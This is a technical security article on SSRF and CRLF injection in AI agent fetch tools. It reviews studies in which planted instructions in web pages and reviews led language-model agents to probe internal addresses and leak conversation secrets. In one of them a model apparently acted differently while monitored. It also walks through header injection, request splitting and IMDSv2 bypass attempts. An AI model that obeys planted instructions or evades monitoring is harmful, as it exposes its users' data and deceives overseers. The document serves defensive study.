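| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

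In the basic version, 143 of the 280 direct attempts succeeded, but few models were near that average. Llama carried out all 40, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 carried out none.

The models in between did not save their refusals for the most harmful requests. GPT-oss and Gemini both made the unauthorized change every time, although GPT-oss never gave away the user records and Gemini refused every port probe. Most operators would probably rather an outsider learn that a port is open than delete their users. In the published example, the attacker claims to be doing authorized maintenance and deletes an account named "test", which may have looked like routine work.

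Obeying a user and obeying a planted instruction were also quite separate behaviors. DeepSeek and Qwen complied with nearly every direct request but never followed the instructions in the planted review. A company that tests its chatbot only by typing attacks into the chat would learn little about how the agent handles a hostile page.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian emphasize that the planted review's successes against Llama rose from six to ten under the hardened instructions, and they say the hardening amplified the attack. However, they also changed the review for that test, adding a false notice that the list of permitted URLs now included the internal page. Since both changed, the experiment cannot show which caused the increase. It does show that other text can override a list of permitted addresses that exists only in the prompt. A false notice would have no effect on a list in the fetch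 tool's code.

### How far the refusal rates can be trusted

The zeros in the table are weaker evidence than they look, partly because the ten attempts were not independent. Each one followed the model's earlier answers in the same conversation. Claude Opus 4.6's refusals to probe ports shrank from long explanations to nearly single words, which suggests that the model was partly following its own earlier refusals. A fresh conversation has no earlier refusals to follow, and an attacker can start as many as the application allows. Even if the attempts were independent, a model that complied a quarter of the time would refuse all ten in about 6% of tests.

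The researchers' success counts may also miss some requests. Except in the blind attack, they counted an attempt as successful only if the agent opened the URL and repeated the data in its reply. A model that opened the internal page but withheld its contents would have scored as resistant, although the SSRF had already happened. The researchers state that Claude never opened the URL, but they don't say this about the other models.

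The attacks were fairly easy to recognize. The published examples use the literal loopback address, which a model can identify from the text alone. The text does not reveal the internal address when a harmless-looking name resolves to one, because the model does not see the result of the DNS lookup, or when a public URL redirects to one. The researchers also did not refine their wording against the models that refused, as a determined attacker would, although they did notice that simple, well-known injection phrases no longer worked reliably on the newer models.

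The models had a tool for opening URLs, and the basic instructions did not prohibit loopback addresses. Developers have good reasons to make the same kind of request, such as when testing a site on a laptop. Some of the compliance in the table was therefore within the models' instructions, which is another reason not to leave the rule to the model's judgement.

### Instructions hidden in link previews

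The February 2026 URL-preview study by Lan and colleagues measured how often an agent follows a planted instruction when doing so leaks data to an outside server. It did not test requests to internal addresses, but the two cases are similar in that the model must either make or refuse a request the user never asked for.

The agent in this study automatically retrieved a preview of any page the user mentioned. The user always asked for a summary. The researchers hid an instruction in the page's title, description, body or link text, telling the agent to send a secret from the conversation to the attacker's server. They also varied whether the URL led to the page directly or through a redirect, and whether the agent was to send the secret in one request or split it over four. They tested each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for a total of 480 runs.

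The agent sent data out in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%). This happened in 238 of the 240 runs that required one request and 185 of the 240 that required four, where the longer instructions gave the model more chances to make a mistake. In 95% of the successful attacks, the answer to the user looked harmless. In 120 control runs with ordinary pages, the agent never contacted the attacker's server.

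Prompt-based defences helped only somewhat. The researchers tested them with the instruction in the page body, where all 30 undefended runs leaked data. Telling the model never to follow instructions from web content reduced this to 20 of 30 runs. Tagging the web content as untrusted data made no difference, and combining the two defences still left 17 runs that leaked. When code enforced a list of permitted domains, the agent still tried to send the data in every run, but the code blocked it each time.

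The results for two filters that inspected the content of requests are harder to interpret. No data got past either filter, but the agent attempted a request in only 23% of the runs with a keyword filter and in none with a filter for random-looking strings. The second filter therefore apparently had nothing to block. A filter that acts on a finished request should not change what the model attempts. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided random-looking strings while the monitoring was active, but they don't explain how it could have detected the monitoring.

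The domain list also shows why a defence against leaks may not work against SSRF. The list kept the agent from sending data to unlisted hosts, but it included the company's own internal server, so a planted instruction could have sent the agent there.

The 88% figure comes from one small model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, in a set-up that favoured the attacker. The secret was visible in the conversation, and the model's instructions covered little beyond how to call a tool. Lan and colleagues argue that larger models might do worse, since they follow instructions more reliably. TicketOracle gives some reason to doubt this, because five of its seven models, all much larger, never followed the planted review. But the two studies used different instructions and goals, so comparing them can't show whether larger models do worse.

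Automatic previews may also let requests bypass the model. If the agent's software previews every URL in a message, it will try to preview internal ones too unless its code checks for them. The model receives the preview only after the software has made the request.

### Warnings in tool descriptions

In July 2026, Shi and colleagues published a more hopeful result from adding security warnings to tool descriptions, which models use to choose tools. Only 7% of the 1,856 tools they collected from 100 MCP servers had any security guidance in their descriptions.

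SpellSmith works in two stages and does not change the server's code. It first estimates what could go wrong from a tool's name, description and schema, and rewrites the description to list the sensitive operation, the arguments an outsider might control, the likely kinds of flaw and the calls to reject. Then, before the agent runs a call, it prompts the model to reconsider whether the call fits the user's intent and whether its arguments look dangerous.

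The researchers tested SpellSmith with GPT-4o and 792 attack prompts. They based the prompts on real vulnerabilities in which outside input reaches a sensitive operation unchecked, and used ten known techniques for getting around a model's refusals. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Tool description | Without reconsidering | With reconsidering |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.61% | 2.19% |
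| With a generic warning | 21.63% | 0.67% |
| With a warning about the wrong flaw | 9.89% | 0.17% |
| With SpellSmith's specific warning | 6.69% | 0.04% |

With both measures in place, only one of the 792 prompts ever succeeded. Reconsidering alone reduced the success rate from 57% to about 2%.

In the third row of the table, a warning about the wrong flaw worked much better than a generic but accurate one, and nearly as well as the specific one. This suggests that the model did not need to understand the flaw and that a detailed warning made it more reluctant to use the tool. If so, it may also have refused legitimate calls. Shi and colleagues did not measure this, which is an important gap because refusing every call would prevent these attacks but make the agent useless.

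The study also provides little evidence about SSRF in particular. Only three of the 53 vulnerabilities behind the benchmark were SSRF flaws, and the researchers did not report results by type. The attacks came through the user's prompt, so the researchers did not test instructions planted in a web page. They also did not adapt the attack prompts to the new descriptions, as a real attacker probably would. GPT-4o was already an old model by then, and newer models may respond differently.

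### What a refusal is worth

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that the vulnerability usually comes from the application rather than the model, and that the choice of model changes how likely an attack is to succeed. Their experiment clearly supports the second claim, since the number of successful direct attacks on the same application ranged from 0 to 40 depending on the model. It is weaker evidence for the first claim, because they deliberately built TicketOracle without any checks and tested no version that validated URLs in code.

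The Pydantic AI and Laravel cases are better evidence that the flaw is in the application. In both, the server made the dangerous request without any decision by a model, and the developers fixed the flaw by changing only the code. TicketOracle's design also suggests that the flaw is in the application, because an assistant that looks up concerts doesn't need to accept a URL from the model. It could accept an event identifier and build the URL itself, as the researchers recommend, so the model could not supply an internal address.

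The claim applies less well to requests that leak data to public sites, because a correct address filter allows them. Something other than the fetch tool has to decide whether such a request serves the user, because the tool lacks the information to do so.

The best reason to count refusals as a layer of defence against SSRF is that the model may catch requests that the fetch tool cannot. When a hostile email leads an employee's agent to a wiki page that the employee may read, the fetch tool cannot distinguish the request from a legitimate one. The model has both the email and the employee's actual request in its input, so it is the only part of the system that could detect that the two don't match. The preview study shows that it may fail to do so, but without it nothing checks the instruction.

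Protections written in code also fail. Shi and colleagues examined 41 MCP server vulnerabilities that developers had tried to fix and found that four were still exploitable. Pydantic AI's first fix was incomplete, and a check in Vercel's library let attackers through. If a model stops half of the attempts before they reach a faulty filter, that helps.

The model's refusals and the code's filter tend to fail on the same requests. A filter often fails because the attacker has disguised the destination, for example behind an ordinary domain name or an unusual way of writing an address. The same disguise is likely to get past the model, which has less information about the destination than the filter does. Refusals help most when the address is obviously internal and the code has no filter, but a simple filter would also stop those requests.

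Refusal rates are also a poor basis for a security guarantee, because they can change without any change to the application. TicketOracle can switch models without modification, so an operator who did this to save money could go from the bottom row of the table to the top one. Small failure rates also matter at scale. SpellSmith's 0.04% comes from attacks typed by a user, but if the same rate held for a planted web page, about 40 of every 100,000 agents that read the page would make the request.

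A model's refusals can make a vulnerable application look safe. A tester who typed internal addresses into TicketOracle's chat while it ran on GPT-5.2 would have seen only refusals and might have reported that the application was safe, even though its fetch tool would open any address. Testers can find this flaw by bypassing the model and calling the fetch tool directly with addresses it should reject. The code that downloads attachments, builds previews and handles MCP logins needs the same test.

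## How CRLF injection changes a request

A fetch tool that connects only to permitted addresses can still send a harmful request, because an attacker may influence what the tool writes after the connection opens. In CRLF injection, the attacker does this by getting a CRLF (bytes 13 and 10) into a value that the tool puts in the request.

MITRE's *CWE-93* describes the weakness as a program using CRLF as a special element, for example to separate lines or records, and failing to neutralize it in its input. The weakness also occurs outside HTTP. MITRE's examples include a mail program that spammers could send through because a line break in a name or address added mail headers, and log files in which a line break started a forged entry. An agent's logs can be forged in the same way if its fetch tool decodes URLs and then logs them, since a crafted URL can add a record of a fetch that never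 happened. Escaping line breaks before logging them prevents this.

MITRE's *CWE-113* covers the same weakness in HTTP headers. Until June 2022, it described only response splitting, in which a web server writes an attacker's line breaks into its reply. MITRE then extended it to requests, after a suggestion from the security researcher Jonathan Leitschuh. This addition is the relevant part for fetch tools because they write requests.

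Sources use these terms differently. *RFC 9112*, the HTTP/1.1 standard (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke), gives "CRLF injection" as another name for response splitting alone. Security advisories often say that an attacker can "smuggle" a second request, but the standard defines request smuggling as hiding a request by exploiting differences in how several recipients parse the same bytes. CRLF injection needs only one recipient, even one that follows the standard perfectly.

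### One value becomes two headers

Suppose a fetch tool accepts an argument called `topic` and copies it into a header. To write the header, its code joins the text `X-Topic: `, the value and a CRLF. If the value is `tea`, the result is one header. If the value is `tea`, then CR and LF, then `X-Note: hi`, the tool writes these bytes:

| Bytes | Text | Source | How the server reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
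| 88 45 84 111 112 105 99 58 32 | `X-Topic: ` | Tool | Name of the first header |
| 116 101 97 | `tea` | Value | Value of the first header |
| 13 10 | CR LF | Value | End of the first header |
| 88 45 78 111 116 101 58 32 104 105 | `X-Note: hi` | Value | A second header |
| 13 10 | CR LF | Tool | End of the second header |

The server receives an ordinary request:

```
GET /article HTTP/1.1
Host: www.example.com
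X-Topic: tea
X-Note: hi

```

This is header injection. A server that does not recognize `X-Note` ignores it, so this example is harmless. In a real attack, the danger depends on which header the attacker adds and what the server does with it. An extra `Host` header should achieve nothing, because servers must reject a request with two `Host` headers.

If a tool already lets the model set any header, header injection adds little. It matters when the injected line bypasses the developer's limits on which headers the tool may send.

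### A second request on the same connection

An empty line marks the end of a request's headers, so a value with two line breaks in a row can end the request early. If no header indicates a body, the server reads whatever comes next as a new request, which is called request splitting. Schwartz explains in *RFC 9931*, a 2026 update to the HTTP/1.1 standard, that the server cannot detect the extra request because HTTP/1.1 requests carry no identifying number.

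The attacker writes the second request from its first line, so they can choose a method and path that the tool would never use. For example, a tool that sends only `GET` requests may deliver a `POST` request that changes data. The tool's URL checks cover only the first request. The leftover lines of the original request arrive after the attacker's text, and if they don't form a valid message, the server should answer with a 400 error. An unexplained 400 error straight after a successful fetch may therefore indicate an attempted injection.

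The attacker usually does not see the response to the second request, because the tool reads only one response. According to Fielding and colleagues, a client must not process, cache or forward extra data as a separate response. A client that breaks this rule and reuses the connection could return the second response to a later, unrelated fetch.

Both requests travel over the same connection, so they normally reach the same server. MITRE still lists SSRF as a possible result of splitting, and one way it can happen is through a proxy. A client sending a plain HTTP request through a proxy puts the full URL in the first line, and the proxy connects to the host in that URL. A second request on that connection can therefore be addressed to a host that the tool's own check would have refused. The proxy can still refuse the request if it has its own rules about destinations.

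### Services that do not use HTTP

Injected lines can also reach a service that doesn't use HTTP. GitLab's *CVE-2026-1527* (2026), an advisory on the HTTP client library undici, warns that an attacker could end the HTTP request early and send raw data to Redis or Memcached. These programs keep data in memory for other software and accept commands as lines of text. They cannot interpret the HTTP request, but an injected line may be a valid command. The advisory also lists the search engine Elasticsearch as a non-HTTP service, although programs usually connect to it over HTTP.

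The IETF's HTTP/2 standard calls this a cross-protocol attack and notes that it can reach poorly protected servers in private networks. Such servers normally listen on internal addresses, so the attacker usually also needs SSRF to make the tool connect to one. Encryption makes the attack much harder because, if the URL begins with `https`, the tool starts with an encrypted handshake, and a service that expects plain text never receives the injected line in readable form.

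### Why `%0d%0a` in a URL usually does nothing

The percent-encoded form of CRLF is `%0d%0a`. It consists of six ordinary characters with the byte values 37, 48, 100, 37, 48 and 97. None of them is 13 or 10, so a fetch tool can safely write this line:

```
GET /article?topic=tea%0d%0aX-Note:%20hi HTTP/1.1
```

The server reads it as a single line. It divides the message into lines before decoding the query, so a decoded line break cannot change the structure of the request.

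The encoded characters become dangerous if a component decodes them before the tool writes to the connection. For example, the tool might copy the topic from the URL's query into the `X-Topic` header. Functions that read a query normally decode its values, so the header code receives a real CR and LF and writes two headers. A gateway that decodes a path before forwarding the request can cause the same problem.

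Decoding a string twice can also produce a line break. The text `%250d` becomes `%0d` after the first decoding and a carriage return after the second, so a check between the two does not detect it. Following Berners-Lee's rule against decoding a string twice prevents this.

Some developers reject incoming text that contains `%0d` or `%0a`. Fielding and colleagues describe this as a common defence that relies on a weak assumption that only URL decoding can produce a line break. Decoding base64 (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits), expanding XML entities or converting between character sets can also produce one. The filter also rejects some legitimate URLs, because browsers use the same codes for line breaks in multi-line form fields.

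### Line breaks in a tool call

An attacker who can influence a tool call does not need percent-encoding. JSON does not allow a raw line break inside a string, but it does allow the escapes `\r` and `\n`, which stand for CR and LF:

```
{
  "name": "fetch_article",
  "input": { "id": "42", "topic": "tea\r\nX-Note: hi" }
}
```

The program around the model has to parse this JSON to read the arguments, and parsing turns the escapes into bytes 13 and 10. A schema that requires only a string accepts the value. The program can't ban line breaks from every argument, because emails, notes and source code contain them.

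The characters could end up in several parts of a request:

| Part of the request | How a tool call could supply it |
|---|---|
| Header value | A language, topic, cookie or custom header |
| Host | The URL, or a separate argument for the server's name |
| Path | The URL, or an identifier that the tool inserts into a URL |
| Content type | The file type given for an upload |
| Proxy settings | A proxy address, or extra headers for the proxy |

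A tool whose only argument is a URL exposes the host and path. Tools that upload files or call other companies' services tend to expose more. A model may change a strange-looking argument before sending it, as Sun and colleagues observed in their work on VIPER-MCP, but an operator can't rely on this.

### What the HTTP standards require

RFC 9110, the standard for the parts of HTTP that all versions share, calls header values "invalid and dangerous" if they contain CR, LF or NUL (byte 0, which some programs treat as the end of a string). *NUL-IN-HEADER-VALUE*, a page from a set of tests for web servers, quotes this rule, which requires a recipient to reject the message or replace each such character with a space. For HTTP/1.1, Fielding and colleagues add that a sender must not write a CR without an LF after it in the first line or the headers, and that the URL part of the first line must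 contain no whitespace.

The recipient's duty gives little protection against CRLF injection. In the `X-Topic` example, the server parses the injected line break as the end of the value, so it never finds a line break inside the value. It can detect a NUL or a stray CR, but only the sender has the information about where the value was supposed to end.

A filter that looks only for the pair CR LF misses an LF on its own, which many servers also treat as a line break. The tool has to check for each character separately.

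This check is easy to get wrong because HTTP once allowed a header value to continue on the next line if that line began with a space or tab. The current standard forbids senders from folding headers this way in ordinary messages, but a library that still supports folding has to let some line breaks through. Email uses folding too. Exploit Intel's *CWE-93*, a list of 196 vulnerabilities of this type, includes a header injection flaw in Python that arose from folding email headers (CVE-2025-11468).

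### How URL parsers strip line breaks

Line breaks are not valid in a URL, but browsers have long tolerated them. Browser makers maintain several web standards through an organization called WHATWG, and one of those standards, *URL*, makes this tolerance a rule. Its parser records an error, removes every tab, CR and LF from the text, and continues parsing. If a line break splits `www.exam` from `ple.com`, the result is `www.example.com`.

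The parser decodes the host of an `http` or `https` URL and rejects the URL if the decoded host contains CR or LF. It leaves `%0d%0a` encoded in the path and query. A tool that builds its request from the parsed URL without decoding it further will therefore not write a line break from the URL into the request.

van Kesteren (2024), an editor of the standard, defended the stripping rule in a discussion on GitHub. He argued that all implementations already follow it, so WHATWG cannot remove it, and that it would be unwise for Python to produce different results from browsers. Such differences can be a security problem in their own right. A check that searches the original text for a forbidden host name will miss the name if a line break divides it, and the parser then puts the name back together. The check should use the parsed URL.

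Stripping CR and LF characters protects only the URL, not header values, content types, proxy settings or a path that the tool builds after parsing.

### What HTTP/2 changes

HTTP/2 sends binary frames, with a length for each piece of data and a number for each request, instead of separating headers with line breaks. According to PortSwigger, a web security company, recipients parse these messages at predefined offsets, which leaves much less room for ambiguity. If a header value contains CR and LF, they remain two bytes inside that value and do not create a new header or a second request.

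CRLF injection becomes possible again when another program translates the HTTP/2 message into HTTP/1.1. Many websites have a front-end server that accepts HTTP/2 and forwards requests to older software behind it. The IETF's HTTP/2 standard therefore also bans NUL, LF and CR from header values, and forbids intermediaries to forward a message that contains them. This minimum check does not cover the special fields that hold the host and path. The IETF warns that joining those fields into an HTTP/1.1 request line is unsafe unless the program has fully validated them.

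GitLab's *swift-nio-http2* reports that SwiftNIO, a networking framework for Apple's Swift language, let CR, LF and NUL pass from HTTP/2 requests to an HTTP/1.1 server behind it. Mondoo's *GHSA q3g2 m552 3r9c* explains that the framework checked header names against a list of forbidden names but never checked the header values.

The operator of a fetch tool can't tell what happens behind a website's front end. Clients generally fall back to HTTP/1.1 when a server doesn't offer HTTP/2, so an attacker who chooses the server can in effect choose the older protocol. The tool should therefore reject these characters whichever version it uses. openSUSE's *CVE 2025 57804.patch* shows this check in a Python HTTP/2 library, where each byte of every header value is checked for NUL, LF and CR.

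Programs differ in which control characters they reject in header values, beyond NUL, CR and LF. In a message to the IETF's HTTP working group, Obenour (2025) noted that browsers treat only these three as invalid and let scripts send other control characters, although the HTTP/2 and HTTP/3 standards are stricter.

### Rejecting the characters at the point of writing

The most reliable place to stop CRLF injection is the code that writes the message to the connection. A simplified version for headers looks like this:

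```
def write_header(connection, name, value):
    line = name.encode() + b": " + value.encode()
    if any(byte in line for byte in (0, 10, 13)):
        raise ValueError("CR, LF or NUL in a header")
    connection.write(line + b"\r\n")
```

The order of the steps matters. The function converts the text into the bytes it will send, checks those bytes, and then adds its own CRLF. The program has finished any decoding before the check, so the check works the same way whether a line break started as `%0d%0a`, a JSON escape or base64.

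The check works on bytes because converting text to bytes can create a line break that was not in the text. MITRE's examples include a JavaScript framework that allowed request splitting through a request's path. The description matches a 2018 flaw in Node.js, a program for running JavaScript outside the browser. Node.js shortened each character of the path to a single byte, which turned some unusual but harmless-looking characters into CR or LF.

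The first line of the request needs the same check, plus a check for unexpected spaces, because spaces separate its parts. Fielding and colleagues recommend allowing only the core protocol library to send CR or LF in the headers, and preventing applications from writing directly to the connection. Developers can then put the check in one place instead of in every tool.

Raising an error is better than deleting the CR and LF characters, because an error stops the request and leaves a record. Deletion joins the text on either side of the line break into a value that nobody intended, and it hides the injection attempt from the operator.

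Agent developers usually use a library instead of writing this code themselves. They can still accept only known-good values for arguments with a narrow purpose, as MITRE recommends. A language code, for example, needs only letters, digits and hyphens. They can also test the library by putting a harmless line break in each argument of a request to a test server and confirming that the library rejects it. MITRE rates automated source code analysis as highly effective for this weakness, because the tools trace input from where it enters a program to where the program writes it out.

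### One missed field is enough

The undici library had a function, `isValidHeaderValue()`, for rejecting line breaks, but three parts of its code failed to call it. Version 5.8.2 fixed the first omission, which affected content types that an application set explicitly (CVE-2022-35948).

The second, CVE-2026-1527, became public in March 2026. It affected the `upgrade` option, which a client uses to ask the server to switch to another protocol. The library placed the option's value directly between the header's name and a CRLF. The developers added the check in versions 6.24.0 and 7.24.0.

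Those versions still contained the third flaw. GitLab's *CVE-2026-15157* (2026), published in August, concerns uploads. If an application sent an object that resembled a file and set no content type, undici copied the object's own `type` property into the header without checking it. By then, undici checked every other header. An operator who had installed the March fix promptly was still vulnerable until versions 6.28.0, 7.29.0 and 8.9.0 appeared.

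JavaScript's standard file-like object, the Blob, removes line breaks from its type, so the August flaw required an imitation or modified Blob. The flaw also did not affect the common `fetch()` function, which checks headers separately, so a tool that only read web pages with `fetch()` was not exposed. An upload tool that let the model name the file type could have been exposed if it used undici's lower-level functions with a package that builds imitation Blobs from user input. GitLab names three such packages.

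Python's flaw was in its code for connecting through proxies. To open an `https` page through a proxy, a client first sends the proxy a `CONNECT` request that names the destination, such as `www.example.com:443`. If the proxy accepts, it opens a connection and passes all later data through unchanged. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-1502* (2026), CPython, the standard version of Python, did not reject CR or LF in the host or headers of the `CONNECT` request.

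Injected lines in a `CONNECT` request go to the proxy, not to the website. The client sends them before it sets up the encrypted connection to the site, so an `https` URL does not prevent the attack. If a company uses an egress proxy to control where its agents may connect, the attacker's text reaches the program that enforces those rules.

The Python Software Foundation published the flaw on April 10, 2026 and fixed it in six release series, from 3.10 to the 3.15 test versions. In late August, GCVE's copy of Red Hat's data listed 348 product entries as fixed and 156 as still affected.

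Schwartz describes a related problem with `CONNECT` that requires no injected line break. Some clients forward data before the proxy has agreed to open the connection. If the proxy refuses, it goes back to reading HTTP/1.1 and may treat that data as a new request from the client. This could matter for an agent that runs untrusted code and relays the code's traffic through a proxy. Under Schwartz's rules, a client that relays untrusted traffic must wait for the proxy's approval or ask it to close the connection after the request. A proxy that refuses must generally close the connection.

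Python has had other flaws of this type. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-0865* describes missing checks for newlines in header names and values. Exploit Intel's list includes CVE-2025-15282, which allows header injection in Python's `urllib.request` through `data:` URLs, which contain their content instead of pointing to it.

### Evidence of attacks

The threat of CRLF injection to agents is inferred from these library flaws. The advisories on undici and CPython describe what an attacker could write into a request, but none mentions an attack on an AI agent.

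There is also little sign that anyone has exploited the two flaws from the spring. MITRE's *undici is vulnerable to CRLF Injection via upgrade option* (2026) includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that lists exploitation as "none", and CISA gave CVE-2026-1502 the same rating. CISA made these assessments one and three days after publication, so they don't cover later attacks. In late August, GCVE's record included a statistical forecast of about a 0.6% chance that someone would exploit the CPython flaw in the following 30 days.

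The three 2026 flaws in undici and CPython are rated medium severity, between 4.2 and 5.7 out of 10, partly because an application must pass an attacker's text to an unusual field. The CPython rating is also based on the assumption that the attacker already has high privileges. This assumption is weaker for agents, because a model may fill in any argument that a tool offers, using text that a stranger wrote. But few fetch tools have an argument for the proxy or the upgrade option. The tools most likely to be exposed are those that let the model supply header values or the type of an uploaded file.

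## When header injection makes a forged request more powerful

SSRF and CRLF injection are separate flaws, but each can provide a capability the other lacks. In a basic SSRF, the attacker chooses the URL and the fetch tool sets the rest of the request, usually a `GET` with fixed headers. An internal service that requires another method or a special header will reject that request, even though the tool can reach the service. An attacker who can also use CRLF injection to add lines to the request might be able to meet those requirements.

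### What IMDSv2 requires

AWS introduced version 2 of its metadata service, IMDSv2, in 2019, the year of the Capital One theft. Version 1 answers a plain `GET`, but with version 2 a program needs two requests:

1. It sends a `PUT` request with a header that states how long a token should last, from one second to six hours. The service replies with a secret token.
2. It sends a `GET` request for the data, with the token in another header.

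When an operator requires tokens, a request without a valid one gets a 401 error, according to AWS's *How Instance Metadata Service Version 2 works*. A token works only on the machine that requested it, but credentials obtained with it can be used elsewhere.

AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* explains the reasons for this design. Websites and browsers rarely use `PUT`, so programs that relay web requests often don't support it. AWS examined web application firewalls, the kind of program involved in the Capital One theft, and found that the vast majority don't let `PUT` requests through.

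The secret token gives more protection than a fixed header, which anyone can look up in the documentation. AWS found many SSRF flaws that let attackers set headers of their choice, so they could send a fixed header too. Attackers can't guess the token, so they have to complete the `PUT` request and read the reply first. AWS says this protects against the vast majority of real SSRF flaws, but gives no figures.

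IMDSv2 has two further protections. A reverse proxy normally adds an `X-Forwarded-For` header with the original caller's address when it passes an outside request to a server behind it, and IMDSv2 refuses to issue a token if the `PUT` request has this header. It also limits how far the token can travel. Each network packet carries a counter that every router reduces by one, and a router discards the packet when the counter reaches zero. The counter starts at 1 by default in the reply containing the token, so a program on the machine receives the reply, but a machine misconfigured to forward traffic for others discards it instead of passing it on.

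The packet limit does not stop SSRF through a fetch tool on the machine itself, because the reply only has to reach the tool. It also does not always keep the token from a tool in a container, which runs an application separately from the rest of the machine. According to AWS's *IMDSv2*, machines running Amazon Linux 2023 require version 2 by default but have a packet limit of 2 so that containers can use the service.

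IMDSv2 gives much less protection when an agent has a general request tool that lets the model set the method and headers. The model could request a token, read it in the result and send it in a header on the next call, without injecting a line break. A tool for reading web pages should therefore not let the model set the method or headers.

None of these protections applies if the service still accepts version 1. AWS's *Configure the Instance Metadata Service options* lists "token optional" as a permitted setting. AWS counts the calls that still use version 1 to help operators turn it off safely. It also marks each set of credentials with the version that delivered it, so an access policy can reject credentials obtained through version 1.

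### What an attacker would have to add

Header injection alone does not get past IMDSv2, which requires a `PUT` request to issue a session token. The tool has already written `GET` at the start of the request, and an added header can't change it. An attacker can use request splitting to send the `PUT` as a second request.

But the token arrives in the reply to that second request, and the tool normally doesn't read that reply. The attacker needs the token before writing the request that uses it, so an attack on IMDSv2 takes at least two rounds and some way to see the reply containing the token.

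Request splitting is more dangerous when a single request does the harm and the attacker doesn't need the reply. *Security Bugs in Practice*, an account by a Mozilla engineer, describes such a case in Firefox Accounts, the Firefox browser's login system. It involved the Node.js encoding flaw that turned harmless-looking characters into CR and LF. Mozilla's public server sent plain HTTP requests to an internal data store. In most of these requests, the server encoded the user's email address as hexadecimal digits, but in requests to delete an address, it put the raw address in the path. The engineer added a specially chosen address to an account and then deleted it, which made the server send the data store a second request.

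The test request was harmless, but the engineer concluded that an attacker could have reset another user's password or created an account for someone else's email address. Mozilla found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw in production, and deployed a fix in just under 24 hours. An intern had already corrected the odd encoding for tidiness, but the change had not yet shipped.

Mozilla found two other places where the same Node.js flaw could split a request. One sent notifications to a host that the user chose, so the extra request was one an attacker could have sent themselves. The other could reach any host from Mozilla's development environment, but a proxy with strict rules blocked it in production.

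In the exploitable case, the attacker did not have to choose a destination because the server was already connected to the data store. Mondoo's *CVE-2018-12116* describes the extra request in this Node.js flaw as going "to the same server" as the first. The claims about Axios depend heavily on where the extra request goes.

### The Axios flaw of April 2026

Axios is a JavaScript library for sending HTTP requests, with about 45 million downloads a week. On April 10, 2026, its maintainers disclosed a flaw, CVE-2026-40175, said to let attackers combine header injection and SSRF to bypass IMDSv2. Docker's *CVE-2026-40175* preserves the original advisory, which warned of "Full Cloud Compromise".

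In the attack described there, a flaw in another library lets the attacker plant a value containing line breaks and a complete `PUT` request for a token. The application later makes an ordinary request to a fixed address, without the attacker's involvement. Axios adds the planted value to the headers and sends the whole text, and the metadata service answers the hidden request. The attack succeeds only if every step works.

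#### Planting the value

The first step uses prototype pollution, a flaw specific to JavaScript. Most objects in a JavaScript program inherit properties from one shared object, the prototype. If an attacker can add a property called `colour` to the prototype, nearly every object without its own `colour` inherits the attacker's. Programs usually become vulnerable by copying nested input into their own objects without checking the property names. Tool-call arguments are nested input too, so an agent that merges them into its settings without this check could be exposed.

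Such flaws do occur. The current advisory, OSV's *Axios has Unrestricted Cloud Metadata Exfiltration via Header Injection Chain* (2026), names four widely used libraries that might contain one, and states that Axios does not supply this step itself.

#### Passing it on

The second premise is that Axios copies the planted property into its headers. Miggo, a security company, disputed this and published a test in which Axios did not pick up the planted header, because it reads only each object's own properties when it merges its settings, not those inherited from the prototype.

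Despite that result, GitLab's *CVE-2026-44490* (2026), published in late May, describes a different way to inject headers in Axios 1.15.2. A function that merges settings did read the prototype and copied the planted headers into outgoing requests, so an attacker could add a header without a line break.

Polluted settings could also redirect a request. Intruder lists a flaw in Axios versions before 1.15.2 that made Axios use planted values for five settings, including the base address it puts in front of relative URLs and the local socket it connects to. For SSRF, changing these settings is much simpler than hiding a second request in a header. However, none of the five directly changes the method, so a redirected `GET` still could not get a token from IMDSv2.

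#### Getting line breaks past Node.js

The third premise fails in ordinary use. On a server, Axios normally sends requests through the HTTP module built into Node.js, which validates header values automatically, according to the Node.js documentation. In *Axios CVE-2026-40175*, Jackson gave the module a header value containing a line break and got an error before the module sent anything.

Raul Vega Del Valle, who had reported the flaw, agreed with Jackson that the attack should not work in real production applications. He said that Bun and Deno, two alternatives to Node.js, also block the line breaks. He considered the flaw real "on the library level" because Axios passed on unsafe values without checking them, even though the runtime then rejected them.

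Axios lets developers replace its adapter, the part that sends requests. A custom adapter that writes text straight to the connection would bypass the check in Node.js. Jackson considers this setup very unusual.

r3verii (2026) found that Node.js checks a request's path when a program creates the request, but not again when it later writes the path to the connection. Seven libraries, mostly proxies and HTTP clients, let other code change the path in between. In a test with one of the proxy libraries, a single incoming request produced two outgoing ones. The Node.js security team replied that this was not a vulnerability under its threat model. Axios is not among the seven because it never exposes the unfinished request to other code.

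OSV's *CVE-2026-42037* describes another flaw in how Axios uploaded files before version 1.15.1. Each part of a multipart upload has its own headers inside the request body, and a line break in a file's type could add lines to them. The check in Node.js doesn't catch this because it doesn't inspect the body. The added lines can change how the receiving server interprets the upload, but they don't create a second HTTP request.

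#### Reaching the metadata service

Even without the check in Node.js, the example in the advisory would not reach the metadata service by itself. The application in that example connects to an internal analytics server. The hidden request names the metadata service in its `Host` header, but the connection is already open and the header can't redirect it, so both requests go to the analytics server, which has no token to return.

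An attacker who can inject headers has two main ways to reach the metadata service. The application may already be sending its own request there, or the connection may run through a proxy that forwards each request to the machine named in the `Host` header. According to a machine-written summary in Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-40175*, one public demonstration needed both a custom adapter that wrote to the connection directly and a proxy configured to forward requests anywhere.

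If the proxy runs on another machine, `169.254.169.254` refers to that machine's metadata service, so any stolen credentials would belong to the proxy's role. IMDSv2 rejects the token request if the proxy adds `X-Forwarded-For`. Otherwise, the attacker still has to read the token and send it back in another request. The published attack only requests the token and does not achieve the cloud compromise described in the original warning.

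### How a critical flaw became a medium one

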